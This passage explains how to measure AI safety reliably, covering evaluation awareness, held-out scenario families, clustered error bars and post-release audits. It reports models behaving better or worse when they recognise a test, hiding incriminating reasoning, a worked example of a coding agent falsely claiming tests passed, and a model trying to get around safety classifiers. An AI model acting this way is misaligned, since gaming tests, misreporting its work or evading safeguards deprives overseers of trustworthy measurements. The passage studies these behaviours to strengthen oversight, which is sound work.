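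In one test from the o3 study, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Nobody can yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading. Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

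### Behaving differently because of it

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that a leading model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The released o3 occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and the team found that this recognition made it less likely to act covertly. o3 may therefore behave less well in real use than it did in those tests.

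Causal evidence matters here because simple comparisons can mislead. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 misbehaved less in environments where it mentioned being tested more often, but differences between the environments explained the link. When a scenario is obviously artificial and offers little incentive to misbehave, a model will often mention being tested and rarely misbehave, even if the remarks have no effect on its behavior.

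Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its apparent belief that it is being tested without changing the prompt. In a technique called steering, they find the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates test prompts from real ones, then shift the numbers along that direction while the model writes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) did this with several open models. The table shows how often three of them carried out harmful tasks in scenarios presented as real.

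| Model | No steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered away from "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Qwen3 fits the usual worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. It complied twice as often when steered away from the idea of a test, so an ordinary test could hide half of the risk. The other two models became more dangerous when steered towards the idea of a test, perhaps because harmful acts seem acceptable in an exercise with no real victims. A test would make these models look worse than they are. Evaluators therefore can't use one fixed correction for test awareness, because even the direction of the error depends on the model.

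Nayan and colleagues obtained similar results by steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. The share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded rose when they steered towards "test" and fell when they steered towards real use, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions did not reproduce the effect, so disturbing the network does not explain it by itself. In other models, steering a single layer had hardly any effect on how well they distinguished tests from real use. Strong steering may also push a model into states that never arise in ordinary use, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what happens in practice.

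Changing the prompt is less precise but closer to normal use. Nayan and colleagues added different introductions to the same harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. The models complied with 18.0% of requests with no introduction, 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told the situation was real. If belief in a test were the main influence, the last two introductions should have had opposite effects. Instead, both lowered compliance, perhaps because both signal that the answer matters.

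Other studies find little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1% between observed and unobserved conditions.

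These results count against a large effect in every model, but comparing answers with and without a remark about being tested has a weakness. If a model recognises almost every test, the answers without a remark also come from tests it has recognised. The comparison would then find no difference even if the model behaved quite differently with real users. In favour of an effect, Bharadwaj summarises a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. Overall, the evidence supports a real effect in some models, but nobody can assume its size or direction in advance.

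### Why a held-out scenario family is not enough

Ecologists detect a classifier's reliance on familiar backgrounds by holding out whole sites from training. The closest equivalent for a safety evaluation is to hold out a scenario family, a group of tests built from one template or idea. This can show that a model has learned to behave well only in the kinds of scenario it was trained on, but if every family looks like a test, it can't reveal whether the model behaves differently in real use.

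Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others. The table combines these invented rates with the recognition rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2.

| Where the developer measures | Taken for a test | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any conventional family, held out or not | 99% | 1.1% |
| Replayed conversations | 14% | 8.7% |
| Real use | 5.4% | 9.5% |

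In the first row, for example, the rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%. A developer with five families could hold out each one in turn and get about 1.1% every time. This agreement would look like excellent transfer to new situations, but the rate in real use would be almost nine times as high. Adding a sixth family would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

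The most important assumption is the 99% recognition rate, because GPT-5.2 reached it only when asked directly whether it was being tested. A model may recognize fewer tests while working on the task. If it recognized half of them, the measured rate would be 5.5%, still well below the real rate.

Moth researchers would make a similar mistake if they tested a classifier on photographs from one website after another and never on pictures from a trap. Each website would be new to the classifier, but all of them would contain sharp photographs taken by people. Moth researchers can see what these photographs have in common, whereas the designers of a safety test may not have noticed the feature that lets a model recognize it. Even if they remove that feature, a better model may find another.

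In the OpenAI study, models recognised tests at equally high rates whether the tests measured alignment or ability, were public or private, and used questions or agent tasks. Keeping a test secret or changing its subject therefore didn't hide that it was a test. Rewriting prompts to remove the signs helps somewhat. When Singh and Chaudhary replaced test-like wording in 200 prompts that small models had recognised as tests, the models changed their answer to "real use" about 48% of the time. Adding realistic detail may not be enough either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task itself was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

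## Designing a safety evaluation with the ecologists' methods

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, and its staff have caught the agent reporting that a project's tests had passed when it had not run them. The company wants to know how often this will happen to customers. The example and its figures are invented, but the methods come from ecology and from AI researchers who have adapted them. Here, "tests" are the small programs that check a project's code, and the "evaluation" is the company's measurement of its agent.

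### What counts as a false report

The team counts a run as a false report if the agent claims in its closing message that the tests passed, but its command log contains no completed test run after its last change to the code. A person can settle most cases by reading the log, much as an expert checks a species label by looking at the photograph. Few safety properties are so easy to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out any comparison with a trusted standard because no such standard exists for properties such as situational awareness.

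Safety evaluations often have weak construct validity, which is the match between a test and the property it is meant to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Another 2026 paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, gives a reason to read logs as well as final results. If evaluators record only whether an agent succeeded, a small syntax error counts the same as deleting a whole branch of a project. They would also miss a lie about the tests if the invented agent fixed the bug correctly.

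Developers already track similar behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

### Listing the sites

The closest equivalent of a camera site is a scenario family. The team lists the features that might change the agent's behaviour, then builds families from combinations of them.

| Feature | Examples |
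|---|---|
| Repository | Small new library, fifteen-year-old banking system, phone app |
| Tools | Tests finish in seconds, tests take over an hour, test command is broken |
| User | Professional programmer, beginner, script that nobody is watching |
| Length of task | One edit, an afternoon, a whole night |

These examples alone allow 81 combinations. The team chooses 30, some because they are common and some because a false report would be tempting. Several people write the families independently, so that no single writer's habits affect them all.

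Dropping a family of scenarios just because it looks strange would be a mistake. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a popular way of using coding agents in which a script resends the same prompt until the task is done, often overnight and unattended. The prompt may tell the agent to continue until it has met every requirement. An evaluator could easily have rejected such a scenario as too artificial.

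The model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, may also belong on the list. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how closely results from two scaffolds agreed on which models were best. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the result ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. If customers can run the invented model in other companies' scaffolds, an evaluation in the company's own scaffold may not apply to those customers.

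Details should also vary within each family. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts at OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same screen. A script that replayed them without reading the screen solved 71.1% of the tasks, and the model solved 70.6%. On the team's own benchmark, which changes the data, appearance and starting screen, the script solved 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

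Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which people will use an agent, but the company can estimate how much its list leaves out. It draws 500 random customer sessions with its previous agent and sorts them into the families. Fifty fit none of them, so the list misses about 10% of earlier use, give or take three percentage points. This estimate doesn't cover new kinds of use that arrive with the new agent.

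### Holding out whole families

The team uses ten families for development, where it rewrites unclear tasks, adjusts the grader's instructions and trains the agent to report honestly. It keeps the other 20 for the final evaluation and looks at their results only after freezing the agent, the tasks and the grader. If runs from one family were on both sides of the split, the agent could learn to be honest about one broken test command in one template, as a wildlife classifier can learn one camera's background.

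The grader needs the same separation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had succeeded. The graders recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, but a grader tuned on short tasks can't be assumed to work on long ones.

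If the team sees the final results and then retrains the agent to improve them, the 20 held-out families become development families, and the team needs new held-out ones. All the families may also be recognisable to the agent as tests, so the team replays real sessions as a separate check.

### Reporting each family

The team runs the agent 50 times in each of the 20 held-out families and has people check every run. They find 60 false reports in 1,000 runs, an average of 6%. The table also shows how common each family was among the earlier sessions.

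| Family | Runs | False reports | Rate | Share of earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests take over an hour | 50 | 28 | 56% | 1% |
| Test command is broken | 50 | 12 | 24% | 3% |
| Tests need a missing password | 50 | 7 | 14% | 2% |
| User is in a great hurry | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% |
| Five other families | 250 | 8 | 3.2% | 30% |
| Eleven other families | 550 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| No matching family | – | – | – | 10% |

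A customer whose tests take two hours needs to know the 56% rate rather than the 6% rate. Chance partly explains why this family has the worst of the 20 rates, but a 95% interval for this family alone runs from about 42% to 69%, so chance can't explain most of the difference. The breakdown also suggests a fix, such as letting the agent continue while slow tests run.

The average doesn't forecast real use either, because it counts every family equally. Weighting each family's rate by the family's share of earlier use, and treating the five grouped families as equally common, gives 2.9 false reports per 100 sessions. Those all come from the 90% of sessions that match a family, so the forecast for matching sessions is 2.9 ÷ 0.9, or 3.2%. The rate in the other 10% of sessions could be anything, so the forecast for all sessions ranges from 2.9%, if none of those sessions contain a false report,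 to 12.9%, if all of them do.

Ameur and colleagues use the same kind of range where there are no labelled examples to calibrate a grader. In one of their simulations, the range for an agent's success rate was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. An estimate that assumed the grader's error rates were the same on long runs as on short ones was 43.1%, below the range.

### Calculating the uncertainty by family

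If the 1,000 runs were independent, the standard error of the 6% average would be about 0.75 percentage points. But runs within a family tend to have the same result, with a correlation of about 0.3 in this example. By the survey formula for cameras, the 1,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 64 independent runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language-model evaluations. In a slightly simplified form, it is

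$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i (s_{ic} - \bar{s})\right)^2},$$

where *s<sub>ic</sub>* is the result of run *i* in family *c* (1 for a false report, 0 otherwise), *s̄* is the average and *n* is the number of runs. At the average rate, each family would have three false reports. The worst family has 25 more than that, which contributes 25² = 625 to the sum, and each family with none contributes 9. The total is 838, its square root is about 29, and the standard error is 29 ÷ 1,000, or 2.9 points. That is almost four times the naive figure. Miller found a ratio of about three on a real reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, but only 1.1 on another.

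Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that even clustered intervals are too narrow when there is little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size they tried. This matters for the invented evaluation, which has just 20 clusters. Miller's method gives an interval from 0.3% to 11.7%. A rough alternative is to put 64 runs into the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples and rates near zero, and gives about 2% to 15%.

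Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Applied to families, their formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + w/N}{M},$$

where *M* is the number of families, *N* is the number of runs in each, *τ*² is the variance of the true rates between families, and *w* is the average variance between runs within a family. More runs reduce only the second term. Going from 50 to 200 runs per family would raise the effective sample size from 64 to 66. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 40 families would raise it to about 122. Hardy and colleagues found something similar for rankings of models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise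 it from 0.44 to 0.75.

Ignoring clusters can also make agents appear to differ when they don't. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by repository.

A serious objection to all of these intervals is that the designers came up with the families themselves instead of drawing them at random. D'Oro and colleagues deal with this by treating the apps in their benchmark as a fixed set and resampling only the scenarios within each app. If the company also treats its 20 families as fixed, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points either way, but the result then applies only to those families. The interval from 2% to 15% applies to further families the same designers might have written. Neither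 interval covers situations they would never have thought of.

Many evaluations include no such calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks from 2018 to 2024. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples. The calculation is no longer an obstacle, since *evalci* (2026) provides free software for it.

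### Stating the conditions

The company then writes down what the result covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests naming the populations, tasks, time frames, settings and AI versions to which a finding should apply. For the invented agent, the statement could read:

> Version 1.0 falsely reported that tests had passed in 6% of 1,000 runs over 20 scenario families that we had not used for development. The 95% interval for similar families is about 2% to 15%. The rate was highest, at 56%, in the family whose tests take over an hour. We forecast a rate of 3.2% in customers' sessions that match our families. Such sessions made up about 90% of sessions with our previous agent. These results are for default settings and our own scaffold. They do not cover later versions or users who try to provoke false reports.

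A company could make such a statement true but useless by limiting it to a few easy conditions. The 90% figure helps prevent this, because readers would see that a narrow statement covers only a small share of use.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a "Validity Case" that links each claim to its evidence, its limits and the uses it permits. If the evidence turns out not to support the claim, the institution has to permit fewer uses, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions based on it. Under this approach, the company might promise to switch off unattended sessions if the measured rate exceeds 6%.

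Developers already state some test conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs ability evaluations at its highest reasoning setting and safety evaluations at its lowest, because most use is at the lowest. Testing safety at that setting is sensible for estimating typical behaviour, but the results may not hold at higher settings.

### Checking the forecast after release

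The company publishes its forecast before release, so that it can't adjust the figures once it knows the outcome. OpenAI fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 only after the release, though before the team had looked at the outcomes. A month after releasing its agent, the invented company measures the real rate:

1. It draws 100,000 random sessions, and the grader flags 3,000 of them.
2. People read 300 random flagged sessions and 700 random unflagged ones, and compare the agent's report with the log.
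3. They confirm 210 of the 300 flagged sessions (70%), which scales up to 2,100 false reports among the 3,000.
4. They find 14 false reports in the 700 unflagged sessions (2%), which scales up to 1,940 among the other 97,000.
5. The total is 4,040, a rate of 4.0% with a margin of about one point either way.

The grader flagged 3.0% of reports as false. On the development families, it had caught 90% of false reports and passed 99% of honest ones. Correcting the 3.0% with these rates gives 2.2%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. The correction failed because the grader caught only about half of the false reports in real use.

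This is a simple version of the random audit that Ameur and colleagues recommend. In their simulation, a grader judged four agents. When they corrected every agent's score with the same pair of error rates, the average error reached 24.5 points for one agent, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked all four agents correctly. With a random audit, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

The audit has to be large enough to give a precise corrected figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concluded that 48 labelled examples per condition were too few. If a few large customers supply most of the sessions, the company should also calculate the margin of error by customer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters and the grader's error rates together, so the interval includes both kinds of uncertainty.

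The 4.0% is within the forecast range for all sessions. To check the 3.2%, the company has to sort the audited sessions into families and leave out those that match none. Sorting also helps explain any difference by showing whether customers brought a different mix of tasks or the agent behaved differently on the same kinds of task.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that ordinary product statistics, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether it helps users to verify its work. False reports could even improve these statistics, because a customer who believes that the tests passed ends the session satisfied.

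Privacy is a harder problem because the company can read only the sessions that its contracts and its customers' choices allow, and customers who refuse may work on different code. OpenAI's study had the same limit, since Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. In this example, a program could compare reports with logs on the customer's own computers and send back only the counts. That would work for clear cases, but not for behaviour that takes judgement to recognise.

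Users also adapt. Some will learn to ask for the test log, and others will hand over longer tasks as they come to trust the agent, so the company has to repeat the audit. Repeated checks need wider intervals. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 results, the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. With a method designed for continuous checking, which produces wider intervals, the figure was 99.5%, but that method assumes that the true rate stays constant.

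In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, when it monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, the model had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. How close that figure is to the true rate depends on how many attempts the monitor misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in a working customer-service system, and concluded that a rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate.

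### When there are no failures

If a failure has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*) calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at this 5% threshold.

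The limit depends on whether the runs are independent. If the invented agent had made no false reports in 1,000 independent runs, the limit would be 0.3%. If those runs came from 20 families, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same family, the effective sample size would be 64 and the limit would be closer to 5%. The company would have to take the 0.3 from an earlier evaluation, because it can't estimate a correlation from results that are all the same. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

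The limit also applies only to the population the company sampled, and it is little help against very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. Ruling it out would take about 30 million independent conversations without a failure. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce the failure about once a day.

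Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

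### The case for unrepresentative tests

A random sample of real use measures how often a behavior happens, while a stress test checks whether it can happen at all. For the invented agent, the team might combine tests that take six hours, a customer who threatens to cancel the contract, and an earlier log that already contains a false report. If the agent lies in 40 of 50 such runs, the team can't use that 80% rate to predict how often it will lie to ordinary customers. But the company now knows that the agent can lie under pressure, and has 40 examples for improving its training and its grader. Williams and colleagues also regard conventional stress tests as necessary alongside their replayed conversations.

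A clean result on a hard test can also be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a test that a dangerous model fails 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails 10% of the time. A single pass is then nine times as likely to come from the acceptable model as from the dangerous one, if both were equally likely beforehand. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them without harm, if the question were whether harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If the two models fail the hard test 90% and 85% of the time, a pass favours the acceptable one by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are hard to know. The company could train a copy of its agent to make false reports and see how often the test catches it, but the copy may not behave like an agent that learned to lie by itself.

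Evaluators should run each hard prompt many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and warns that three or fewer runs per prompt are too few to show that a model never fails.

Some newer methods try to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for one to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.001%.

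*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous questions in a small sample. The paper estimates the probability *p* that each question produces a harmful answer, and finds that −ln *p* for the worst question tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%, so −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 questions should have a probability of about 2%.

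When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely at scale, but not to rule one out. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the sampled ones. A hostile user who rewrites a question after each refusal breaks that assumption, so for such users the developer can report only which failures its own testers provoked, with which tools and in how much time.
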